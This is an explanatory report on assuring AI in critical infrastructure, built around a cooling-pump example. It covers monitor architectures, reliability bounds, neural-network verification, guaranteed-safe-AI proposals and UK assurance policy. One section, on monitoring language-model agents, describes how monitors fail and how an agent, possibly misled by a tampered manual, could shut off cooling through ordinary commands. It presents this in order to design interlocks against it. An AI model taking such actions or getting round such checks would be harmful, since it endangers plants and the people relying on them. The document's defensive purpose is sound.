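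However, experiments have repeatedly shown that engineers can't assume such channels fail independently. Suppose two networks each miss one bearing failure in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same failure once in 10,000. But suppose one failure in ten develops at low load, and each network misses 10% of those failures and none at normal load. Each network still misses one in 100 overall, but both miss the same failure once in 1,000 ($0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$), even if their errors at low load are independent.

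A physical model, such as the heat calculation for the bearing, can be a more diverse check than a second network because it isn't trained on the same examples. Suppose the calculation predicts that a healthy bearing will run 45°C above the cooling water at tonight's load. If the water is at 20°C and the bearing is at 80°C, the bearing is 15°C hotter than predicted, and the plant can raise an alarm even if the network reports no problem. The calculation won't help if the temperature sensor is wrong, and it could miss a cracked bearing that hasn't started to heat up.

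Fixed rules can also expose errors. For example, a rule that bicycles aren't allowed on motorways would let a car's software reject its AI's report of a bicycle there, which could be a picture on the back of a truck. But the rule would be dangerous if a cyclist had strayed onto the motorway, so the car should slow down and keep checking instead of ignoring the report.

Operators can also restrict the conditions in which the AI works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing these conditions into "micro-ODDs", small operating domains each with its own backup guard. In slow traffic, a car might rely on radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce its speed. Engineers would then have to assure the component that recognises which domain the car is in.

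Finally, people can check some outputs without knowing how the AI produced them. An operator might test an AI-generated switching plan on a digital twin, a computer simulation of the plant, before using it. The AI can then be wrong most of the time and still be useful. If 5% of its plans are acceptable, 90 independent attempts have about a 99% chance of including at least one acceptable plan.

The checker has to be very reliable, though. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 plans are good, and the checker passes all of them along with 1% of the bad ones. It will then approve 95 bad plans, about 16% of all the plans it approves. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that an AI design may be too original for the checking tool. For example, software for simulating ordinary aeroplanes may not be able to analyse one whose left and right sides differ.

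### A monitor architecture in detail

Adelard's monitor architecture combines several of these ideas. To see how it works, suppose the plant lets a second network adjust the pump's speed to save electricity. The engineers define three sets of conditions, here with invented figures:

- The safe region comes from the hazard analysis. The plant needs a flow of at least 400 litres per second and a bearing temperature below 90°C.
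- The effective region is where the supplier's specifications and tests show that the network works well, such as with cooling water between 5°C and 25°C.
- The operational envelope is the normal range of conditions, such as a flow of 450 to 600 litres per second and water between 8°C and 22°C. It should lie inside both of the other regions.

Three kinds of monitor watch for departures from these conditions.

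| Monitor | What it checks | Pump example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether inputs and surroundings are suitable for the AI | Water temperature | Complex inputs, such as images, are hard to check |
| Health | Signs of trouble inside the AI component | The network's reported confidence | It usually depends on the AI it is checking |
| Behaviour | Whether the AI's outputs stay within safe limits | Requested speed and resulting flow | Limits strict enough to be safe may remove the benefit of using AI |

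If the water reaches 27°C during a heatwave, the network is outside its effective region, but the plant is still safe while the flow is adequate. The environment monitor can switch the pump to a fixed speed that provides enough cooling. If the network slows the pump too much, the behaviour monitor has to act early enough to keep the flow from falling below 400 litres per second. If the flow can drop by 10 litres per second each second and the fallback needs three seconds to reverse the drop, the monitor must act by the time the flow reaches 430 litres per second. The envelope ends at 450 to leave some margin.

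Adelard cautions that real regions are rarely this neat. A network can give bad outputs at scattered points within its effective region, and the environment monitor won't detect them because the conditions look normal. The behaviour monitor will catch an output that makes the flow unsafe, but not one that merely wastes electricity.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when a system has many inputs, because each reading may be normal while the combination is new, such as a high flow with an unusually low motor current. Some detection methods examine the network's outputs or internal values, while others require changes to the network, which can make its predictions less accurate. Adelard advises against relying heavily on any of these methods because they all assume that the training data match what the network will see in service. For an AI that inspects photographs, it may be easier to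 install lights and monitor their brightness than to make software recognise every badly lit photograph.

Sometimes there is no need to judge the network's output. If every pump speed from 70% to 100% provides enough flow, a conventional controller can limit the network to that range. The controller should also limit how quickly the speed can change, because a network that reacted to small amounts of sensor noise could otherwise keep speeding up and slowing down the pump within that range. With both limits in place, the plant would be safe even if the speed were chosen at random, so its managers would need separate evidence that the network was worth having.

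Monitors can also collect early evidence that the assurance case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should keep a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, even without a collision, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the design may be at fault. The plant could likewise count how often the flow falls below 450 litres per second, without waiting for it to reach 400.

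### The arithmetic of a model and its monitor

Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to calculate the reliability of a complex system with a simple backup. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might be able to claim that it has no design faults.

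Imagine that the plant lets the bearing network stop the pump directly, with the electrical trip as backup. A demand occurs whenever a bearing starts to fail. The network misses one demand in 100, so $p_A = 10^{-2}$. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the trip is imperfect, meaning that at least one kind of bearing failure exists for which it wouldn't act, so $p_B = 10^{-3}$. A perfect trip never fails, so both can fail only if the network misses the demand and the trip is imperfect:

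$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B = 10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-5}$$

This is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect trip fails every time the network does. Multiplying the two numbers is valid because whether the trip has a design fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If $p_B$ instead meant that the trip failed on one demand in 1,000, its failures might coincide with the network's, so multiplying would not be valid.

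The result depends on several assumptions:

- The network's failure rate comes from tests that represent the demands it will face in service.
- The claim of perfection covers the trip's whole design, including whether it responds to the right condition. Random hardware failures need a separate calculation.
- Either the network or the trip can make the pump safe on its own.
- Nothing they share, such as a sensor or a mistaken requirement, can make both fail.
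- The assessor's doubts about the two numbers are independent. This would be false if a missed failure made the assessor wonder whether anyone had understood the requirements.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ to the bound to allow for shared causes and related doubts, giving $C + p_A p_B$. They suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$, the recommended limit for shared causes in British nuclear assessments, which brings the pump's total to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the engineers made the trip ten times less likely to be imperfect, the total would fall only to $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, so they would do better to look for shared causes.

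The bound averages over the assessor's uncertainty. Leaving aside $C$, the trip is probably perfect, in which case it will stop the pump on every demand the network misses. But there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is faulty, and then both systems could fail together on as many as one demand in 100. A good safety case would state both figures, because repeated failures are much more likely with a faulty trip than you would expect from the average.

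The assessor may also be unsure of $p_A$ and $p_B$. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, addresses this problem. Their rule, which Littlewood and Rushby quote, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% sure that the network misses no more than one demand in 100, and 90% sure that the chance of an imperfect trip is no more than one in 1,000, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure of the $10^{-5}$ bound. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to backups that are only "quasi-perfect".

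False alarms can cost more than the failures a monitor prevents. A monitor needs to catch a dangerous event only when one occurs, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. If $d$ is the number of demands a year, $F$ is the number of false stops a year, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of a missed failure and a false stop, then

$$\text{expected yearly cost} \le c_1 d\,(C + p_A p_B) + c_2 F$$

Suppose a bearing starts to fail once every five years, and a seized bearing costs £10 million. With no trip, the expected cost is $0.2 \times 0.01 \times £10\text{ million} = £20{,}000$ a year. Adding the trip reduces this to no more than £40. But if the trip also stops a healthy pump once every two years, at £50,000 each time, false stops cost £25,000 a year, so the plant would be financially better off without the trip.

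To break even, the trip would have to cause no more than about one false stop every two and a half years, or one in 79 million checks if it checked the bearing every second. The plant would still want the trip if a seized bearing could injure people, but its engineers would have good reason to reduce false stops.

### Where the approach breaks down

A monitor may need machine learning to perceive the same surroundings as the model. In the Uber crash in Arizona, the car's sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from "vehicle" to "other" and back, then to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again, and it never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly designed monitor would have had the same problem if it checked the car's planned path against the objects this software reported.

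Bloomfield and Rushby compare designs by where the monitor gets its information. In the table, an action checker is a conventional program that decides whether a planned manoeuvre is safe.

| Design | How far engineers can assure it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a conventional backup that does its own sensing | Strongly | The backup doesn't depend on AI, though it may not cover every hazard |
| AI with an action checker that uses the AI's view of the surroundings | Not at all | The checker misses whatever the AI misses |
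| AI with an action checker that has a separate AI view | Not at all, unless something compares the views | Neither view is known to be right |
| Diverse AI perception systems that build one shared view, plus an action checker | Weakly | Different systems may correct some of each other's errors |
| The previous design with a conventional backup | Strongly | The AI layers reduce how often the backup has to act |

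The strongly assured designs are only as good as their backup. Automatic emergency braking is an obvious backup for cars, but in tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A backup with more sophisticated perception could cover more hazards and react more gently, but it would probably need AI.

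A single cause can also make both a system and its monitor ineffective. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in control, but a fault prevented it from sending commands to the pumps. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. In both the control system and the warning system, the designers had made the same mistake about what counted as a healthy computer.

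Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check properties from the safety case, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel between tanks, instead of the detailed software requirements. In this incident, such a monitor could have warned the crew much earlier, with little risk of false alarms.

Some tasks have no safe state for the monitor to fall back on. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was designed to treat any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots needed them.

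A cooling pump has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because stopping it protects the bearing but also stops the cooling. The electrical trip makes the plant safe only if the standby pump starts. In general, a monitor that shuts down a faulty component turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so designers have to provide something else to do the component's job.

### Monitoring language-model agents

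An AI agent plans and carries out actions to reach a goal. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous agent might take, let alone determine which are safe. Without a way to check a plan in advance, a monitor can only react once the system has entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects such agents to be limited to tasks with no safety significance, or to settings where external constraints prevent harm, such as an enclosed space for a robot.

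Suppose the plant's maintenance assistant is an agent that can start and stop pumps and operate valves. A list of permitted commands wouldn't be enough, because the agent could stop the cooling using only ordinary commands, by starting pump B, stopping pump A and then closing pump B's valve. A conventional interlock could instead reject any command that would leave the plant without a running pump connected to an open valve.

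This interlock would work for any sequence of commands, even if an attacker had altered the agent's manual, as in the grid scenario that Thapa and colleagues describe. But it would cover only this hazard, and the engineers would need another rule for each other hazard. Where they couldn't write a reliable rule, they could stop the agent from controlling the equipment and let it only recommend actions.

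Developers can also use language models to check one another. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system in which one model classifies requests, another generates a policy and a third validates it. They accept that such systems can perform well, but see little basis for assurance beyond the diversity of the models. Alternatively, developers can ask a model repeatedly to criticise and improve its own answers. In one experiment Bloomfield and Rushby cite, this method extracted data from materials science papers with about 90% precision, so roughly one extracted record in ten was wrong. If an agent used records of that quality to set a pump's operating limits, the plant would need an independent check on every value.

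## Can the model itself be made understandable or provably correct?

Monitors protect a plant only against hazards that engineers know how to check for. The plant still depends on the model for protection against the rest. The plant's managers could choose a model that people can read in full, or ask for mathematical proof that an opaque network behaves as required.

### Models that people can read

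A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve. To make a prediction, it takes one value from each curve and adds them to a fixed starting value:

$$\text{risk} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{temperature}) + f_2(\text{vibration})$$

For the pump, $\beta_0$ might be 0.10. The temperature curve might rise from 0 at 70°C to 0.20 at 90°C, and the vibration curve from 0 at 2 mm per second to 0.10 at 7 mm per second. These curves are part of the model itself, so their faithfulness to it is not in question. An engineer can print both on one page and check every reading in the operating range, including those at which the alarm stays silent. The engineer would see if the temperature curve fell at any point above 85°C, whereas a SHAP score can be the same whether or not a network has such a dip.

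These curves agree with the pump network when at most one reading is high. When both are high, the network gives a risk of 0.80 but the curves give only 0.40, which is too low to trigger an alarm set at 0.50. GAMs that predict probabilities usually add log-odds instead, but that gives 0.49, which is still too low. Developers can solve this by adding a surface for a pair of inputs, drawn as a contour map. For the pump, this surface would add the missing 0.40 when both readings are high.

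Surfaces are harder to read than curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular methods produce surfaces with such irregular contours that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. He restricts each surface to the shape of a simple lopsided hill. On six tabular benchmarks, the resulting model was about as accurate as a standard GAM and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted surfaces.

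A readable pattern can also be wrong. *FlagGAM* (2026) warns that rules learned from data may reflect bias or quirks of measurement, and that nobody should use them as diagnostic thresholds until domain experts have checked them. Suppose crews have always stopped pumps at 85°C. Few bearings hotter than that would have seized, so the model could learn that extra heat lowers the risk. A neural network could learn the same thing, but an engineer has a good chance of noticing it in a GAM.

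### The cost in accuracy

Rudin's case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions is strongest when they are about as accurate as opaque ones. Researchers disagree about how often that is true. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin.

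*XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally. On five datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within about 0.04 of the best opaque model. On the other two, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.19. The paper's own model came within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six of the seven. The paper classes its model as fully interpretable, but the model relies on features from a sparse autoencoder, so an engineer would need evidence that the labels describe those features accurately.

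In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model ranked 91.7% of pairs of cases correctly and a GAM ranked 90.0%, so the GAM made about a fifth more ranking errors. The paper concludes that an accurate opaque model with explanations shows almost as much as the GAM would have. But it measures this by how well the explanations predict outcomes, and concedes that an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well and still be useless to a practitioner.

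Deep networks may not be the right comparison for tabular data such as sensor readings. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), models that combine many decision trees generally outperform deep networks on such data, and GAMs remain competitive, particularly on small datasets.

GAMs work much less well on images and text. A cracked insulator can appear anywhere in a photograph, so an engineer would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. Similarly, a word's meaning in an outage report depends on the words around it. Deep networks generally do best in fields like these, where data are plentiful.

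A readable model is therefore a realistic choice for predicting pump or transformer failures, forecasting demand, or finding leaks from flow and pressure readings. It doesn't have to match the best opaque model. If the plant needs the pump model to catch 99 failures in 100 and a GAM does so, the safety case gains little from a network that catches slightly more. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points to another option, basing each prediction on similar past cases. Maintenance staff could then see what happened to the five most similar bearings.

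For weld radiographs or written reports, the plant will probably need a neural network for at least part of the task. A network could measure the length of a crack, for example, and a readable rule could determine whether the weld needs repair. The network would still be opaque, but a radiographer could check its measurement with a ruler.

### Proving what a network can do

Formal verification of a neural network checks whether a property holds for every input in a stated region. Even a small region contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so the verifier calculates limits on what the network can output.

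Take a network with a single hidden unit. Its inputs are $x_1$, a scaled bearing temperature between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$, a scaled pump load between 0.1 and 0.3. It calculates

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{score} = 2h - 0.8$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is smallest at $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$ and largest at $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Both are positive, so $h$ also lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the score lies between $2(0.1) - 0.8 = -0.6$ and $2(0.5) - 0.8 = 0.2$. The engineer has therefore proved that an alarm set at 0.3 can never sound in this region. This is good only if no bearings fail at these readings, because the network will miss any that do.

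The limits get looser as the network gets deeper. Suppose the next layer makes two copies of $h$, called $a$ and $b$, and the layer after that calculates $\max(0,\; 2a - b)$. Since $a$ and $b$ both equal $h$, the result is $h$ again and the alarm still can't sound. But simple bound propagation treats $a$ and $b$ as if they could vary separately. It combines the largest $a$ with the smallest $b$ and gets an upper limit of $2(0.5) - 0.1 = 0.9$ instead of 0.5. Each repetition of these layers makes the problem worse:

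| Times the extra layers are repeated | True range of the score | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 to 0.2 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.6 to 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.6 to 0.2 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| 3 | −0.6 to 0.2 | −0.8 to 6.4 |

After one repetition, the verifier can no longer rule out an alarm at 0.3, even though none can occur. The limits are still correct but too loose to be useful.

One remedy is to divide the region into smaller boxes. Cutting both inputs' ranges into ten parts gives 100 boxes. In the worst of them, $h$ lies between 0.46 and 0.50, so after one repetition the score is at most $2(2 \times 0.50 - 0.46) - 0.8 = 0.28$, and the proof works again. But cutting 20 inputs the same way would produce $10^{20}$ boxes, so verifiers have to choose carefully where to cut.

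Better verifiers also track how each unit depends on the inputs, so that $2a - b$ simplifies to $h$. This tracking is no longer exact when a unit could be either zero or positive within the region. The verifier must then either approximate the unit with straight lines or consider the two cases separately, which can produce up to $2^n$ combinations for $n$ such units.

### How large a network can be

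Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving that a property holds or by finding an input that violates it. The table shows its results on five sets of networks.

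| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power flow in an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

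The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first tried to verify them, some questions took days to answer, and some runs never finished. Three tools can now answer all 186 questions, each within a time limit of about two minutes.

The component-life networks from Collins Aerospace are the most similar to the pump model. They estimate how long a part such as a bearing or hydraulic pump will last, using 400 to 800 values from sensor histories. The questions to check are whether the estimate stays stable when several readings change by 5% to 40%, whether it moves in the right direction as the readings change, and whether it stays in an expected range under stated conditions. The pump supplier could ask similar questions about its model, and current tools could probably handle a network of this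 size.

The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because each property covers only changes to one photograph, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller but harder to verify, and the benchmark's designers had also removed properties that a simple method could settle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but this set can't show whether a tool reports proofs too easily, because the designers had removed the properties they could show to be false. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the main track.

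Language models are much further from being verified. The competition's text benchmark uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, whose input is 30 numbers summarising a sentence. A language model produces those numbers, and the proof doesn't cover whether they preserve the sentence's meaning.

Developers can make verification easier by training for it, but this doesn't ensure good performance. One network classified 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images proven to be classified correctly even after any pixel changes within a small limit, was 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly but had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, partly because the verifier ran out of time on more of the images. When the limit was four times as large, the first design's accuracy fell to 57.2% and its certified accuracy to 35.5%.

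Verifiers are software and can have faults. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but the network runs on a computer that rounds. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor should want such a proof before relying on a verifier's result in a safety case.

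The larger limit is that a verifier can only prove properties that an engineer can state precisely, such as that a higher temperature must never lower the risk score. Nobody can write a formula for "this bearing is failing", so no verifier can prove that the network catches 99 failures in 100, and that claim still needs test data.

### Explanations with a guarantee

A logic-based explanation is a set of inputs that is enough to guarantee an output. If $v$ is tonight's readings and $D$ is the set of all permitted readings, a set of inputs $S$ explains an alarm when

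$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } x \text{ also sounds the alarm}$$

Users want the smallest such set, since the full list of inputs always qualifies. A program can begin with every input fixed and free them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether any values of the freed inputs could silence the alarm. If so, the program fixes the last input again. This produces a set from which no input can be removed. Freeing the inputs in a different order might produce a smaller set, so finding the smallest one takes more searching.

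The two pump networks that SHAP did not distinguish show how this differs from a score. Suppose each reading can vary between its usual level and tonight's, and the risk changes smoothly in between.

| Reading held at tonight's level | Lowest possible risk, first network | Lowest possible risk, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Vibration only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

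The alarm sounds at 0.50. In the first network, neither reading alone guarantees the alarm, so the explanation is temperature and vibration together. In the second, the high temperature guarantees the alarm whatever the vibration, so the explanation is temperature alone. An engineer could put that guarantee in a safety case because it covers every permitted reading. SHAP's scores only divide a single prediction among the inputs, so they don't guarantee anything about other predictions.

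The same method can explain why the network raises no alarm, which is more useful for finding missed failures. It might show that the network never raises an alarm when the load is below 20%, whatever the temperature and vibration. An engineer would then know to look for missed failures at those loads.

This guarantee requires at least one verification for each input, so a network with 800 inputs needs at least 800. The method can't handle networks that are too large to verify. It also considers combinations of readings that may never occur, which can make the explanation longer than necessary.

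### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about the whole system, including the physical equipment that the AI controls. David Dalrymple and colleagues described this approach in 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings (a world model), a specification of what counts as safe, and a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. *Safeguarded AI*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls this proof a proof certificate and requires that a computer can check it efficiently.

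Suppose a network controls the cooling pump's speed. Every second it moves the flow $q$ a tenth of the way towards 500 litres per second, while a disturbance $w$ changes the flow by up to 5:

$$q_{\text{next}} = q + 0.1\,(500 - q) + w, \qquad |w| \le 5$$

The specification requires the flow to stay at or above 400. If the flow is at 450, the lowest possible next value is $450 + 5 - 5 = 450$, and from any higher flow it is above 450. A flow that starts at 450 or more therefore never drops below 450. This argument serves as the certificate, but someone must also verify that the network controls the flow as the argument assumes.

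Real systems have too many variables for anyone to find such an argument by hand, so researchers train a second network to supply a neural certificate, a function whose existence implies that the system is safe. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that finding a certificate may be very hard but checking one is much easier. The AI that finds the certificate therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as the checker is.

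ARIA's £59 million programme began in mid-2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical sectors under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

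The programme has since moved away from that goal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a specialised machine-learning team seemed much less valuable. ARIA cancelled that £18 million strand and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

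ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity and is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send over the internet data they once sent over dedicated wires. An earlier US programme, HACMS, is a good precedent. It built formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

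However, a firewall is conventional software, so proving it secure would strengthen the barriers around an AI system without showing that the AI is safe. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA has so far reported mainly tools, models and early applications. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. ARIA has not reported an AI controller running real infrastructure with a proven limit on failures.

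### Is a proof only as good as its assumptions?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof covers the world model, and the real plant may differ from it. Suppose a proof assumes that disturbances lower the flow by at most 5 litres per second every second, but a stuck valve lowers it by 20. The flow then falls from 450 to 398 litres per second in four seconds and breaks the safety limit, even though the proof contains no mistake.

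A specification can be wrong too. The pump could keep its flow above 400 by running so fast that it wears out its bearing, and the proof would still hold. Bloomfield and Rushby describe proposals for guaranteed safe AI as "speculative". Aviation's history gives their doubts some support, since its software-related accidents came from wrong or missing requirements, which a proof would not have corrected.

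Ammann accepts that trust becomes concentrated in the specification and its assumptions, but replies that people can then focus their checking on these. A hydraulic engineer can tell an assessor whether disturbances ever exceed 5 litres per second, but nobody can tell them whether a million network weights are right. ARIA is funding tools that would find hidden assumptions and unusual cases for people to review. It also wants monitors that compare the real system with the world model during operation. In the valve example, a monitor could raise an alarm after the first second, when the flow fell to 435.

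This is a good reply where the physics is well understood and the fallback is fast enough. It is much weaker for a system that deals with the public, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of what people will do. Even for the pump, engineers have to find every relevant assumption, which is the same difficult work as a hazard analysis, and a proof doesn't help them notice what they left out.

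### What mechanistic interpretability would have to show

Mechanistic interpretability could in principle provide evidence as strong as a proof. Suppose researchers find a simple circuit $g$ that they believe explains how a network $f$ calculates its score. To use the circuit in place of the network, they would need a limit on the difference between them:

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}$$

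If the circuit's score never exceeds 0.2 in the region and $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.1, the network can't trigger an alarm set at 0.3. Current faithfulness tests cover only the examples researchers have tried, so they don't establish such a limit for other inputs.

A statistical claim would be easier to support, but a high average match between the circuit and the network wouldn't be enough. If they agreed on 99.9% of randomly chosen inputs, the network could do anything on the remaining one in 1,000, so the circuit alone couldn't support a claim that the network fails on only one input in 10,000.

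In the near term, interpretability may be more useful as a guide for verifiers. In the example with the extra layers, simple bound propagation failed because it treated $a$ and $b$ as unrelated. A researcher who discovered that both were copies of $h$ could have the verifier check this and then replace $2a - b$ with $h$, which would restore the tight limits. If the researcher were mistaken, the check would fail, so nobody would have to take the interpretation on trust.

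## Who should check AI in critical infrastructure, and on what evidence?

Formal proofs, circuit tracing and checks on training data all require access to the model or its data, which most infrastructure operators don't get when they buy AI. The power plant has a pump model, a contract and the supplier's test report. Its managers have to decide whether that evidence is good enough, or find someone who can.

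### What buyers and regulators can't see

CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, identified three things that stop UK national security agencies from working out which AI from outside suppliers to use. The agencies often understand the technology less well than the companies selling it, suppliers have too little incentive to be open about their systems, and people disagree about who should do which part of the assurance.

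The plant could easily have all three problems. Suppose only 12 of the supplier's 300 recorded failures came from the plant's make of pump. The plant might not think to ask, and the supplier would gain nothing by mentioning it. Each might also assume that the other had checked the model against the plant's sensors.

Regulators are short of expertise too. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the consultancy Adelard, advises ONR to build its own capability by leading research, trials and benchmarking. It also lists basic questions that still need research, such as what explainability should mean in nuclear operations and whether vendors' evidence supports regulators' published principles. techUK also wants investment in regulators' technical literacy.

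The UK's AI Security Institute has specialists who test the most advanced models before release. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share those models and relies on their goodwill.

### Staff who use AI without permission

Some AI never reaches an assessor because staff use it without approval. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people from 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one operator reported no unsanctioned use, and it attributed this to blocking the tools early. Some interviewees thought 80 or 90% of staff used them.

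Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look things up and write code. None of the interviewees reported unsanctioned AI agents or safety-critical uses. They were mainly senior staff describing what they could see, so the percentages are impressions, and frontline use may differ.

Even drafting can affect assurance, because the documents included technical reports, regulatory text and training materials. Suppose an engineer at the plant pastes the supplier's test report into a chatbot and asks whether it supports the claim that 99 in 100 failures are detected. The chatbot's answer doesn't take into account that most of the tests were on another make of pump, and the engineer copies the answer into the safety case. The safety case now contains a mistake, and an investigator would find no record of its source.

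Unassessed AI also arrives inside approved software. One interviewee complained that vendors change the model whenever they want and don't reveal which one is running. An assessment completed in January could therefore cover a different model from the one running in March.

Several interviewees thought that strict bans would push staff onto their own phones, where the employer can't see what they are doing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in its latest annual review that attackers can benefit when staff move sensitive data to personal devices to use unapproved tools, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Many of the Australian operators offered an approved tool instead of a ban. This reduced unapproved use but didn't end it. For safety cases, a plant could also require a named engineer to check any AI-written passage against its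 sources and record which tool produced it.

### Four proposals

The UK government wants a larger industry of independent assessors. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and values it at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of that market. DSIT considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying their processes, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two.

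BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs a consortium that launched in June 2026 to carry out this work. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). A certification scheme would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. DSIT also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. An OECD database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed the fund as active in July 2026.

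The roadmap doesn't cover certification of AI products. The plant might one day be able to hire a certified auditor, but it would still have to check for itself whether the pump model works.

techUK, whose members build, buy and assure AI, concentrates on the operators. It wants each one to decide who is responsible for AI risk, to treat every purchase as a checkpoint, and to keep monitoring systems after installing them. It also wants the government to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it.

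Adelard proposes that the nuclear industry introduce AI in stages, starting where a failure matters least. The first stage covers maintenance prediction, tools that sort alarms, and chatbots that assist staff. The second covers systems that conventional monitors can keep within safe limits, the third covers systems that are harder to monitor but whose failure would be tolerable, and the last covers a few safety-critical uses under tight restrictions. Adelard thinks the industry is still early in a first phase of research lasting one or two years. It expects regulators to accept the first AI in low-integrity applications within about five years, and to accept AI in control rooms during the last phase, for which it allows three to ten years.

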